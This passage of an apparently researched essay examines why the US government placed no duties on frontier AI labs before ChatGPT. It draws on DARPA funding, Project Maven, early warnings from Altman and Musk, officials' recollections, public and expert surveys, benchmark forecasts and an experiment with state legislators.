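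The government had enough money to build a large language model. Stanford HAI estimates that training GPT-2 cost about $50,000, and that training PaLM, a 2022 Google model more than three times the size of GPT-3, cost about $8 million, less than half a percent of the civilian research budget. These estimates exclude salaries and failed experiments, which is why OpenAI's spending was much higher, but even OpenAI's projected costs for 2022 were less than a third of that budget.

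The government also had a computer big enough to train GPT-3 before OpenAI did, but it had no team assigned to try. In 2018 the Department of Energy opened Summit, a supercomputer in Tennessee with about 27,600 Nvidia chips of the kind OpenAI later used for GPT-3. The machine Microsoft built for OpenAI had about 10,000. At a quarter of its theoretical peak speed, Summit could have done the computation to train GPT-3 in about four days. Getting that performance from so many chips would have been very hard in 2020, and Summit's users had other work to do.

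### How funding turns into influence

DARPA's programme managers are typically scientists hired from their field for a few years. If DARPA had paid for GPT-2, one of them would have written the call for proposals, compared OpenAI's plan with its rivals' and decided whether to renew the funding. That job would have required an understanding of language models, so the government would have employed someone who understood them in 2019, when few other officials did.

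The contract would have given that manager some power. DARPA could have made payments depend on particular tests, asked to see results before publication, or required a report whenever a model reached a certain level of ability. For sensitive work, it could have added rules on who could see the model and where OpenAI stored it. A lab working under a classified contract would have had to follow federal security rules instead of setting its own.

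Regular progress reports would also have given the government early warning. DARPA traces its mission to the shock of the Soviet Sputnik launch in 1957 and to a commitment that the United States would cause technological surprises rather than suffer them. An official reading such reports from OpenAI in 2019 could have learned about the scaling results months before the public did.

Without such a contract, the White House learned about frontier AI largely from what the labs chose to publish. If OpenAI had kept its papers on scaling laws and GPT-3 private, as labs later did with much of their research, the case for controlling chips in 2021 would have been much weaker. Buchanan told Practical AI that much of his job was explaining the technology to policymakers. The White House's knowledge of the labs was still limited in 2025. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI for four months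 that year, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan* that he doesn't know "tremendously more" than outsiders about what happens inside frontier labs.

This supports the capacity explanation and suggests that the closing of Congress's technology office in 1995 was only part of the loss. Agencies that fund research need staff who can judge it. When companies took over the most advanced work, the government had less need for such staff, and they had better offers elsewhere.

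But funding gives much less power over a recipient that can get money elsewhere. This had already happened in the chip industry. By the late 1970s civilians were buying far more chips than the military, and Glickman describes how manufacturers turned to the larger market. DARPA tried to become less dependent on mass production, failed, and had to rely on civilian firms.

### Project Maven

In 2018 the Pentagon learned how little power a customer can have. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, had set up Project Maven in April 2017 to bring commercial AI into the military. Drones were recording far more video than people could watch. Jack Shanahan, the general who ran the project, said analysts stared at screens for twelve hours a shift, according to a summary of his talk by Blank, who taught a Stanford course on technology and war. Shanahan's team first looked for a solution inside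 the Defense Department. He said the military's laboratories were doing excellent research but had nothing ready to use. Advisers pointed out how much video YouTube handled every day.

Google took a contract to build software to pick out objects in the footage. When its employees learned of the work in early 2018, more than 3,000 signed a letter demanding that the company withdraw, and some resigned. In June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract, and a few days later it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

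The Pentagon had paid Google for a service and received some of it, but had too little bargaining power to make the company continue. Maven's budget line had grown to $230 million by 2021, according to Stanford HAI, but that was still less than 0.1% of that year's revenue at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Losing engineers would have hurt Google more than losing the contract. Blank adds that twentieth-century companies had kept separate divisions for government work. Google's staff had joined a consumer internet company and did not expect to work on drone warfare.

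Maven survived Google's departure. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), a podcast interview about her history of the project, Katrina Manson says its chief, the Marine colonel Drew Cukor, had wanted Google to build a kind of Google Earth for war, a digital map on which a user could click a dot and target what was there. When Google left, he phoned Palantir, a data company that wanted military customers, and pitched the idea. Every US combatant command now has the resulting system, and American forces have used it in the war with Iran.

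Maven therefore suggests that the Pentagon's money gave it only limited influence. The Pentagon could pay a willing supplier, Palantir, to build a product, but it could not decide what Google did with its own researchers. Maven is weaker evidence about language models, since it began with computer vision and no agency was a major customer for GPT-3. But a federal buyer who wanted to change GPT-3 would have had the same difficulty, because OpenAI had Microsoft's money and a growing list of commercial customers. Bateman and Manson report that by March 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic were in court over who should control military uses of AI.

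### A public computing resource

Congress started work on a public alternative to the labs' computing power. The National AI Initiative Act of January 2021 required the National Science Foundation and the White House science office to set up a task force to plan a National AI Research Resource. The resource would give university researchers, students and some small businesses access to computers, data and technical help that only large companies could otherwise afford.

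The task force began work in June 2021 and published an interim report in May 2022. The resource was still being planned when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and it had no computers, users or budget of its own. The task force finished in January 2023 and asked for $2.6 billion over six years. A small pilot opened a year later. The request averaged about $430 million a year for the whole country, roughly what OpenAI alone had projected spending on computing and data in 2022.

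If the resource had opened in 2020, it could have let university teams train fairly large models and check companies' claims about the companies' own models. It would also have kept some experts outside the labs, where officials could consult them. That would have solved part of the knowledge problem, but the resource would have imposed no duty on any lab, so OpenAI could still have released ChatGPT when it liked.

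### Whether more money would have bought influence

Budget totals alone can't show how much influence the government had, because they don't include the conditions attached to the money or how badly the recipient needed it. Project MAC's researchers depended heavily on DARPA in the 1960s but worked on more or less what they liked. Their successors in the 1970s, who were just as dependent, had to change their projects because officials made different demands.

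Officials also have to know what to demand. Strategic Computing had plenty of money and clear goals, but many of those goals turned out to be beyond 1980s technology. AI Next might have repeated a milder version of this mistake. If Congress had doubled DARPA's AI budget in 2018, the agency would probably have funded more research on reasoning and explanation, much of it valuable, but still had no contract with the people training GPT-2.

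Federal money would have mattered most to a lab with no good alternative. OpenAI was in roughly that position from 2017 until Microsoft invested in July 2019. In 2017 it decided it needed far more computing power than its donors could pay for, and it asked for federal money that year. A large grant in those two years could have come with conditions that OpenAI would have found hard to refuse, but an agency would first have had to believe that a nonprofit with no product was worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

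## What officials and lab leaders say happened

OpenAI's founders approached people in government before ChatGPT, sometimes asking for rules and sometimes for money. Most of the evidence comes from two founders who later fought each other in court and a few former officials who now consider AI extremely important. Emails and articles from the time support some of their memories and complicate others.

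### Altman's proposal for an agency, 2015

In March 2015, nine months before OpenAI's launch, Sam Altman used his personal blog to call for AI regulation. He was then president of Y Combinator, which invests in and advises start-ups. AI worries were already common enough in the industry that the trade site Dataconomy headlined its report *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015).

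Altman wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 2* that superhuman machine intelligence was probably decades away, but that every government should regulate its development. He thought the United States would need a new agency for this, because the government had "broken all trust with the tech community" in the previous couple of years. He was presumably referring to the surveillance that Edward Snowden disclosed in 2013.

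Under Altman's plan, companies working on such systems would periodically show regulators what the systems could do, without having to reveal how they worked. Beyond a certain point, developers might have to work on computers cut off from any network, have a person approve each step that self-improving software took, and let outsiders review parts of the code. The government would fund groups that complied. Altman admitted that the safeguards would probably stop only accidental errors, and that his proposal was not nearly specific enough.

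The periodic demonstrations Altman proposed resemble the light, reversible reporting requirement that Washington never imposed. He argued that such a law would work on private labs because most venture firms and large technology companies don't want to break major laws, so the labs' own investors would help enforce it. But he put the danger decades away, so an official could have agreed with his whole argument and still reasonably left regulation to a successor.

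In private, Altman was in less of a hurry about regulation. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of messages released around Elon Musk's lawsuit, includes an email of 25 May 2015 in which Altman asks Musk whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". Altman thought someone other than Google should build the technology first, and said they would obviously comply with regulation and "aggressively support" it. A month later he mentioned a "regulation letter" that the two had evidently discussed. He wanted to wait until the lab was going before releasing it, and offered to leave Musk's name off. Musk answered, "Agree on all."

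Altman suspected that more people would support the letter once it was out. The delay also helped the lab, which could start work before anyone debated the conditions. In the same email he proposed that he, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires should decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when the answer wasn't obvious. By November he planned to require the board's approval before OpenAI released anything that might endanger humanity. The founders may still have wanted a federal agency, but they were designing a lab that could govern itself without one.

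### Musk's warnings, 2015 and 2017

Musk says he took his concerns about AI to President Obama. In 2023 he wrote that he had used his only private meeting with Obama as president "to encourage AI regulation" instead of promoting his own companies, according to Fortune (2023), which also reports that they had dinner in San Francisco in February 2015. Testifying about the meeting in court three years later, he said, "I really just wanted to warn him about AI," according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Telecomlive's *Elon Musk’s testimony against Sam Altman in OpenAI trial* adds that he said he spent an hour on the subject, and that Obama did not think AI was good enough yet to seem frightening.

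In both versions, the meeting happened and AI was the topic, but they differ on whether Musk asked for regulation or only gave a warning. The difference matters because a president can't do much with a warning alone. Musk also had a motive for telling the story each time. In 2023 he was planning a rival to OpenAI, and in 2026 he was asking a jury to believe that he had cared more about safety than Altman had.

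Obama's public remarks make the reaction Musk describes believable. In an October 2016 interview with WIRED, Obama said he had told his national security team not to worry much yet about machines taking over the world, and to worry more about hostile people breaking into computer systems. His administration's report on AI that month took roughly the same position. If Musk did warn him, Obama heard the argument early and disagreed about how urgent the danger was.

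Musk tried again in July 2017, at a meeting of US governors in Rhode Island. He told them that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of civilisation and that government should regulate it before something went wrong. Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, said he was surprised that Musk wanted rules before anyone knew what they were dealing with. Musk replied that the first step was to learn as much as possible and then decide, which was much the same as Altman's answer in 2015. The exchange between Musk and Ducey is a small example of the Collingridge dilemma.

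Governors were an odd audience for the request because they could propose state laws but had no say over federal research money, export controls or merger review. Musk had sat on two of President Trump's business councils until that June, so he had known how to reach the White House. The warning eventually reached Washington when Barbara Comstock quoted Musk at the House hearing of June 2018.

In the same week as the governors' meeting, Musk was discussing how to make OpenAI bigger. According to Greg Brockman's notes from 13 July, which OpenAI published, Musk said that a nonprofit structure "may not be the right one now". He could consistently want rules for everyone while trying to win under the existing ones. But he thought that DeepMind was well ahead, and strict rules would have slowed the leader too. An official hearing him in 2017 was therefore hearing from a competitor, though his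 fear could still have been sincere.

### The request for billions

According to Transformer's account of New Yorker reporting, Altman warned US intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions, which one official came to see as a sales pitch. *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026) discusses the two reporters' 16,000-word New Yorker profile about Altman and how he presents OpenAI to investors, regulators and world leaders.

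The story depends on what officials told reporters some nine years later. OpenAI's records make the part about money plausible. The company says it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for computing power. That July, Ilya Sutskever estimated that the hardware for AGI would ultimately cost less than $10 billion. Brockman sent his email about a future "Government project" nine days later. So Altman would have been asking officials for about the amount his colleagues were discussing among themselves.

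OpenAI's immediate needs were far smaller. Sutskever estimated that the 5,000 graphics processors he wanted would cost at most $12 million, plus $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. An agency could have considered an $18 million grant without believing anything about AGI, but a request for billions required officials to accept the whole theory at once.

The claim about China is much harder to support. China's national AI plan came out in July 2017, and Musk sent his colleagues a news article about it. But the plan was meant to help farming, manufacturing, security and surveillance. Musk's worry that China would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop" was about theft, not a rival crash programme. Transformer argues that Beijing has never made a concerted effort to pool its computing power, as a serious national attempt at AGI would require.

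Altman may have sincerely misread China's plan. But he had also used the phrase "Manhattan Project" in 2015 for the lab he wanted to build. In his blog post that year, he dismissed the fear that regulation would let another country get there first, saying American companies had a "huge head start" and so much talent. China's plan could have changed his mind, but he also now had a lab that needed money.

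An intelligence official was well placed to check Altman's claim about China but not his claim about computing power. An official who found no Chinese project would naturally have discounted the rest of what Altman said, including the part that turned out to be right. The idea later became respectable, and in 2024 a congressional commission on China made a programme like the Manhattan Project for AGI its top recommendation (The Washington Times, 2025).

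Altman answered his critics only in general terms in the reply that The Decoder describes. He published it in April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his home, an attack he linked to a critical profile that had just appeared. He admitted past mistakes and wrote that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives", but he neither confirmed nor disputed what he reportedly told officials in 2017.

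In court a month later, Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money OpenAI needed, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). He was defending himself against the charge of stealing a charity, so he had a strong reason to say he had no choice. His claim would be stronger if he had first asked the government for money and failed to get it. Musk, his opponent in the case, agreed with him about the cost. In 2018 he had told OpenAI's leaders to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it".

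### What two former officials remember

Ben Buchanan, who gives the most detailed account from inside the government, told ChinaTalk in late 2025 that he arrived at the White House in 2021 with ideas he believed were sound "but couldn't prove to anyone". He expected AI to affect cyber operations and competition with China, and to keep improving as developers used more computing power. He said his colleagues Tarun Chhabra, Chris McGuire, Saif Khan and Teddy Collins shared his conviction about computing power.

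Buchanan published his view at the time, so there is a record of it beyond his own memory. In the summer of 2020, he argued in Foreign Affairs that the United States should pay less attention to data and more to computing power. He doesn't claim to have known everything from the start, and says he "simply found it intriguing" when he began looking into AI in 2014 and 2015.

Buchanan says few people cared about AI in 2021 and 2022 because the world was focused on COVID, Afghanistan and Ukraine. He credits Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, with hearing the group out anyway. Even then, the process was slow. Someone in a meeting told Buchanan he had worked out the theory, "but what we're doing here is practice".

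Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, remembers greater and earlier interest in AI. He recalls watching Xi Jinping's New Year's address in 2018 from his Pentagon office and seeing *The Master Algorithm*, a popular American book on machine learning, on the shelf behind Xi. He says the Defense Department's leadership saw this as "a very clear sign" of what was at stake (Beall 2025, *DoD & AGI Preparedness*).

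The anecdote about the book on a shelf is useful evidence that Pentagon officials were watching Beijing for signs of ambition, though the book itself is weak evidence of Chinese policy. At the time, OpenAI was discussing its own ambitions in public. Buchanan recalls a related problem from his time in office. When defence and intelligence officials were told to take AI more seriously, they could answer that they already did AI and had funded a lot of it in the 1980s. This was true, but it made it easy to miss that large language models were something new.

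Beall also blames the people who were worried about AGI. He told an audience that included some of them that, until recently, many had thought it dangerous to raise the subject in Washington. They called it an "info hazard", meaning information that could cause harm if it spread. Presumably they feared that a government that understood AGI would try to build it first. Beall thinks their silence is one reason many in Washington still didn't know or didn't believe that AGI might come soon.

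The reported meetings of 2017 suggest that this fear had some basis, since intelligence officials heard that year that America had to outspend China. But Beall's explanation can't apply to everyone. OpenAI's leaders testified in Congress, and MIRI, which worried about AGI more than almost anyone, sent comments to the Obama White House. Some of the people most concerned about AGI also helped with Altman's public call for regulation in 2015. He thanked Dario Amodei, later a founder of Anthropic, and Luke Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI, for reading drafts of the post. Beall was also trying to recruit technologists into government, and the story of a past mistake suited that purpose.

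### Who knew, and when

If these accounts are right, a president heard a warning about advanced AI in 2015, intelligence officials heard about AGI and its costs in 2017, and members of Congress heard in 2018 that AGI might come soon. But a warning from Musk or Altman was not good evidence in itself, and before 2020 officials had little other evidence.

OpenAI's forecasts would not necessarily have helped officials. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk and Brockman that within three years robotics should be "completely solved", AI should prove a long-standing theorem and win programming contests consistently, and there should be convincing chatbots. By July 2020, with GPT-3 just out, only the chatbots were arguably close. In the same message he made the important point, correctly, that better hardware had made neural networks work and that spending on it would have to grow exponentially. But an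 official who had read the whole message in 2017 and checked it three years later could fairly have decided that OpenAI exaggerated.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified that before ChatGPT "most of the people at Microsoft were very skeptical" of the claims about AI (O'Brien 2026, *Could anything but profit steer AI?*). Microsoft funded OpenAI's growth anyway, partly because it wanted a way to compete with Google. A few executives could make that investment despite their colleagues' doubts, but the head of a government agency would have had to defend it to Congress and didn't have the motive of competing with Google.

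Scott's recollection is useful because, after his company's investment paid off enormously, he could easily have said that everyone had seen it coming. Altman, by contrast, remembers being frustrated. He testified that when OpenAI's system beat a top player of the video game Dota 2 in 2017, "the world reacted to it somewhat less than I thought they should have".

More contact with the labs would have improved what officials knew, but officials who relied on the labs would also have picked up the labs' mistakes. Katrina Mulligan, who handles OpenAI's ties with military and intelligence officials, said the company briefed senior officials years later, before it released its first reasoning model, a model trained to work through problems in steps. She said OpenAI told officials on the National Security Council and at the Department of Energy that it was four to six months ahead. About five months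 later the Chinese company DeepSeek caught up, The Washington Times reported. OpenAI had the timing about right but had not expected a Chinese lab to catch up first. Altman had apparently made the opposite mistake in 2017, when he overrated China.

### Why so little followed

The witnesses give different reasons partly because they are talking about different years. COVID, the withdrawal from Afghanistan and the invasion of Ukraine all came after 2019, so they can't explain why the warnings in 2015, 2017 and 2018 had no effect. Disbelief is a better explanation for those years. Obama evidently thought the danger was distant. In March 2017 Steven Mnuchin, President Trump's Treasury secretary, said in a public interview that the loss of jobs to AI was 50 to 100 years away and not even on his radar. He later explained that he had meant robots like those in *Star Wars*, but either way he wasn't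 thinking about what OpenAI was building.

For 2021 and 2022 Buchanan's explanation is stronger but still incomplete. A crowded agenda slowed the chip controls without stopping them, so it can't by itself explain why the government put no duties on American labs. Buchanan says the case for the controls didn't depend on AGI, because the same chips were useful for nuclear weapons and code-breaking. Colleagues could therefore agree to the policy without sharing his beliefs about AGI. A rule that made OpenAI report its training runs would have been harder to defend that way in 2021, because its supporters would have had to argue mainly from what they expected future models to do, which Buchanan couldn't prove.

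In *Import AI 410*, Jack Clark, who testified for OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, imagines a policymaker's day in 2025. The official is already dealing with a war in Europe, possible inflation and terrorist plots when a young person with a PhD arrives to say that "something akin to god is coming in two years". To learn whether this is true, the official has to take staff away from other work. The experts they consult disagree about whether AI is hype, a great opportunity or a threat to everyone alive.

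Every response makes somebody angry. Export controls cost a large industry money, and assigning new staff to AI leaves fewer for other work. When officials negotiate voluntary promises, they face companies that send more people to the talks and know far more about the technology. Passing a new law requires a large coalition and uses up political favours. If all of this works, the official has prevented a disaster that most people had never heard of and few of the rest expected.

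Clark is writing about 2025, after ChatGPT had made the subject familiar. Learning about AI and acting on it probably took about as much effort in 2018, but officials had less reason to make that effort. His argument also fits the behaviour of the labs. Altman wanted a new agency in 2015, then reportedly asked intelligence officials for money, and in 2018 Brockman told Congress that no new agency was needed. An official willing to spend time and favours on AI would have had trouble finding out what even one lab, OpenAI, wanted.

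These accounts include the view of only one official who listened and decided to do nothing, the one who called Altman's request a sales pitch. Buchanan and Beall both came to believe that AI was enormously important, and people who believe that are the ones who give talks and interviews about it. A budget official who turned down a meeting with OpenAI in 2017 may not even remember it. The officials who did nothing would be the best witnesses to whether Washington considered acting and chose not to, or never considered it.

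## What surveys, forecasts and experiments show about the public, experts and legislators

Few of the officials who did nothing about AI have said why. But between 2016 and 2022, researchers polled the public, AI researchers and state legislators about AI, and paid forecasters to predict how well models would do on tests. None of these people knew that ChatGPT was coming, so hindsight could not affect their answers.

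### What Americans thought in 2018

In June 2018, the month Greg Brockman told a House hearing that AGI might come soon, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed Americans about AI through the polling firm YouGov. Both worked at Oxford University's Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of the Future of Humanity Institute. Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* (2019) reported that they interviewed 2,387 people and matched them to a sample of 2,000 that resembled the country in age, race, education, religion and party.

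GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI* reports that 82% of the people Zhang and Dafoe surveyed agreed that AI, robots or both "require careful management", while 6% disagreed. In a 2017 European poll, 88% agreed. The statement is very easy to agree with because it doesn't mention any drawbacks, any particular rule or who would do the managing. The budget office's 2020 memo, which placed no requirements on any lab, might have satisfied many of those who agreed.

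People also disagreed about who should be in charge. University researchers were the most trusted to build AI, at 50%, with the US military at 49%. In Zhang and Dafoe's *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), respondents rated all 13 problems they were asked about as important for companies and governments to manage. Data privacy and cyber-attacks ranked highest, according to MIT Technology Review's *Americans want to regulate AI but don't trust anyone to do it*, so the members of Congress who spent the 2018 hearings on privacy were representing their voters fairly well.

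Another question is better evidence of how much people worried. Zhang and Dafoe listed 15 global risks, each of which could badly affect at least a tenth of the world's population, and asked each person to rate five of them for severity and for likelihood within ten years. People thought weapons of mass destruction would do the most damage, and rated natural disasters, cyber-attacks and extreme weather as both likely and severe. They rated harm from AI among the least likely and least severe. This result is more believable because Zhang and Dafoe worked at an institute that took the dangers of AI very seriously, and they had no reason to want it.

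GovAI suggests that people may not have seen AI as a serious global risk, or may have expected the harm to come after the ten years were up. The second explanation has some support, since a third of respondents thought that high-level machine intelligence, roughly AGI, would be on balance bad or extremely bad for humanity. Either way, House members, who face re-election every two years, would have felt little pressure from voters to act.

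The median respondent also gave high-level machine intelligence a 54% chance of arriving within ten years. This is not good evidence that the public foresaw ChatGPT. Taken literally, the same people's answers implied that about eight of the 15 global risks would happen by 2028. One explanation GovAI offers is that people chose answers near the middle of the scale. They may have done the same with AI. Many also knew little about the technology, and most did not think that Google Search, Google Translate or Netflix's recommendations used it.

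Americans were still lukewarm about AI in 2026. In April and May, 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). A similar share of the public, 41%, supported developing AI in 2018, when 22% opposed it, but the questions were different.

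ChatGPT made AI familiar, but AI did not become as big a public issue as people in the field expected. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* scored forecasters' predictions for 2025. The forecasters were about right on test results but overestimated AI's importance to the public.

Schiff (2022), in *Setting the Agenda for AI*, examined federal documents, news coverage and social media from before ChatGPT and concluded that experts still mainly drove the AI agenda. The public did not seem to shape specific policies. If so, experts' expectations would have mattered more than voters'.

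### What AI researchers expected

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a survey from May and June 2016, a few months before the Obama report. Katja Grace's team contacted people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 of them, or 21%, replied. The team asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three pairs, each a year and a probability. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

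Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, just before ChatGPT, and again in the autumn of 2023.

| Survey | Responses | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Autumn 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 |

In the six years between the first two surveys, OpenAI published GPT-2, the scaling laws and GPT-3. The date for an even chance moved only one year earlier, and the date for a 10% chance moved four years later. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) described the forecast as about eight years shorter, down from 45 years to 37, but six of those eight years had passed between the surveys. Over about the next year, which included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date for an even chance moved 13 years earlier. Most of these researchers could have read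 the GPT-3 paper in 2020, so it seems they too needed to see what the models could do.

American officials would probably have consulted American researchers, who expected even slower progress than AI researchers overall. In a 2016 survey, researchers who had been undergraduates in North America gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 74 years, compared with 30 years for those from Asia. The North American group thought it would take about 124 years to automate the job of an AI researcher.

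The exact dates are unreliable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that the wording of the question could double the answer. In 2023, respondents put an even chance of AI automating every task 17 years away when asked to name the year for a given probability, but 34 years away when asked to name the probability for a given year. When asked about every occupation instead of every task, they gave a date of 2116, although the two questions mean nearly the same thing. The shift toward earlier dates after ChatGPT is more reliable than any single date, because even the 34-year answer was shorter than the 2022 average.

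An official who asked these researchers in 2016 or 2022 when to expect more general AI systems would not have heard a reason to act quickly. Terah Lyons fairly summarized expert opinion when she told Will Hurd in 2018 that such systems were "probably decades" away.

The same researchers would have sounded more worried if the official had asked about risk. In both 2016 and 2022, the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5%. About half of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority in 2016, and 69% did in 2022. The 2016 respondents also gave a 10% chance that machines would surpass people at everything by 2025. Anyone who took that estimate seriously had enough reason to support a modest precaution, such as making labs report their largest training runs. Expert opinion is therefore a poor explanation for why Washington took no precautions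 at all, although it explains the lack of urgency well.

### The forecasts for the MATH test

Long-range forecasts like these take decades to check. In August 2021 a group led by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, set up a forecasting contest with questions that would be settled within a year. The contest ran on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accurate predictions, and offered $5,000 in prizes for each question. One question was about MATH, a set of high-school competition problems that Steinhardt's group had published. The best model at the time could solve 6.9% of them.

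The forecasters expected a best score of 12.7% by 30 June 2022. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports that the actual score was 50.3%. That result came out on the day the question closed, so the forecasters would have looked much better if the deadline had been a day earlier. But they also underestimated the best score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, expecting 57% when the best model got 68%.

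The forecasters were too optimistic about a third test, which measured whether a model could still recognise images that someone had altered to fool it. Models gained skill faster than the forecasters expected but became robust more slowly, which is worse for a regulator than fast progress on both.

Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty a forecaster could express, which may have made some of the misses look worse than they were. This limit doesn't explain the miss on MATH. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought that even without it the true score would very likely have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. Samotsvety used software without this limit and gave roughly three-to-one odds that the best score would still be below 50.3% in 2026.

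Steinhardt thinks the typical machine-learning researcher would have predicted less accurately than the professional forecasters. Researchers didn't record enough predictions to prove this, but he himself was surprised in 2021 that the forecasters expected a score above 50% by 2025. At least one person told his group that the test was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do.

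Such a jump had happened before. A commenter on Steinhardt's post pointed out that the best score on LAMBADA, the last-word test that OpenAI later used on GPT-3, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's publication.

Forecasters could learn from the surprise. Steinhardt made new predictions in July 2022, and *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the MATH result a year later fell close to the middle of his range. By January 2025 the best score was 94.8%, according to the page for Barnett's 2021 question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*.

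Other forecasters also underestimated AI progress. From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in a tournament on threats to humanity, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were experts in subjects such as AI, and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions. Both groups underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds that the superforecasters underestimated it more.

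In 2026 the institute asked its panel how long a software task AI models would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. The best figure when the survey opened in April was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed in May, the testing organisation METR had measured Anthropic's Mythos at 3.1 hours, so most of the progress the experts expected by December had already happened.

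A government that had followed the best available advice in 2021 would have been badly wrong about AI progress in 2022. The Obama report had recommended in 2016 that officials track AI milestones and brief their superiors. An office that tracked results against the MATH forecasts would have learned in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, that models were improving much faster than professional forecasters had expected.

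### An experiment on state legislators

An official also has to be willing to listen. In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, political scientists at Purdue University, ran a field experiment to test this willingness among American state legislators. They chose state legislators partly because Congress has too few members for the statistical methods they wanted to use.

Researchers working with an AI think tank emailed each of more than 7,300 legislative offices one of six messages, chosen at random. A message contained a story, expert information or, for the control group, only background about the think tank. Within each group, half of the messages were about technological competition and half about ethics. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police had wrongly arrested because of a faulty facial-recognition match. Every email included links and an invitation to a webinar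 in December. The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on a link, registered for the webinar or attended it.

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports that expert information raised engagement among legislative offices by 28% over the control group, and stories raised it by 34%. These increases are relative, so if 10 in every 100 control offices had responded, stories would have raised that to about 13. The difference between stories and information was too small to show that either worked better.

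State legislators responded to ethics as much as to competition, regardless of party. This is a little surprising, because Schiff had found that federal documents treated ethics as secondary to economic growth and rivalry with China. If members of Congress resembled state legislators, lack of interest was not the reason they gave ethics a lower priority.

Schiff and Schiff's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) also reports that offices engaged much more in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, and in states that had not yet passed any AI law. The first result fits the capacity explanation, since an office needs someone with time to open the email. The second suggests that inexperience made legislators more curious.

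### From interest to support for rules

Clicking a link is weak evidence of how a legislator would vote, so a follow-up survey of the same legislators is useful. Between late 2021 and early 2022, 129 offices in 44 states answered questions about AI policy. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports that 96% supported careful management of AI, and 65% said it was better to start regulating now than to wait. Support was lower when the question named a specific duty, and only 45% would have backed a law requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products.

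The response rate was about 2%, and legislators who fill in a survey on AI are presumably more interested in it than those who don't. Republicans were also overrepresented. Even a random sample of 129 would have a margin of error of nearly nine percentage points. But given the bias towards interested legislators, the true figure was probably even lower than 45%.

The two parties agreed about the risk assessments but not about regulation in general. Two thirds of Democrats preferred formal government rules to softer oversight, compared with 38% of Republicans. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely to support giving government more AI expertise. This matters for the capacity explanation because some legislators did not want government to gain the expertise it lacked.

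Jacobson and colleagues also studied the few binding state laws on AI from these years. In 2019 Idaho gave the public the right to inspect the software that courts use to decide whom to release before trial. A trade group for the bail industry helped write the bill. Its members earn money when defendants have to post bail, and the software threatened that business. The bail industry was established, had experienced lobbyists and wanted AI rules. Few industries had reason to fear GPT-3 in 2020, so Congress was unlikely to hear from a similar lobby about language models.

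The experiment on state legislators is hard to apply to Congress. Members of Congress have far more staff than most state legislators, which suggests that they would have been at least as responsive. But they also receive many more appeals, and Congress had already passed several AI laws by the end of 2021. Interest alone was also not enough to pass a bill, as the failure of the 2022 House privacy bill showed.

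No researcher in these studies asked about a rule for frontier labs. Zhang and Dafoe did their fieldwork before GPT-2 existed, and the emails to legislators were about competition and ethics in general. An advocate who took a bill on reporting large training runs to Congress in 2021 would probably have got a polite hearing. Members would then have asked whether voters cared and how soon the danger would arrive, and an honest advocate would have had to answer that voters cared little and most experts thought the danger was decades away. We don't know whether members would still have backed a reporting requirement that placed little burden on labs, because no researcher asked them.

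## Comparisons with chip controls, other governments and earlier technologies

No one surveyed legislators about imposing a duty on frontier labs, so some of the best available evidence on why Washington imposed none comes from cases where governments did control an advanced technology. The closest case is the Biden administration's decision, eight weeks before ChatGPT's release, to cut China off from the best AI chips. Other governments dealt with the same language models under different laws. Washington had also controlled nuclear energy and genetic engineering within a few years of the discoveries behind them.

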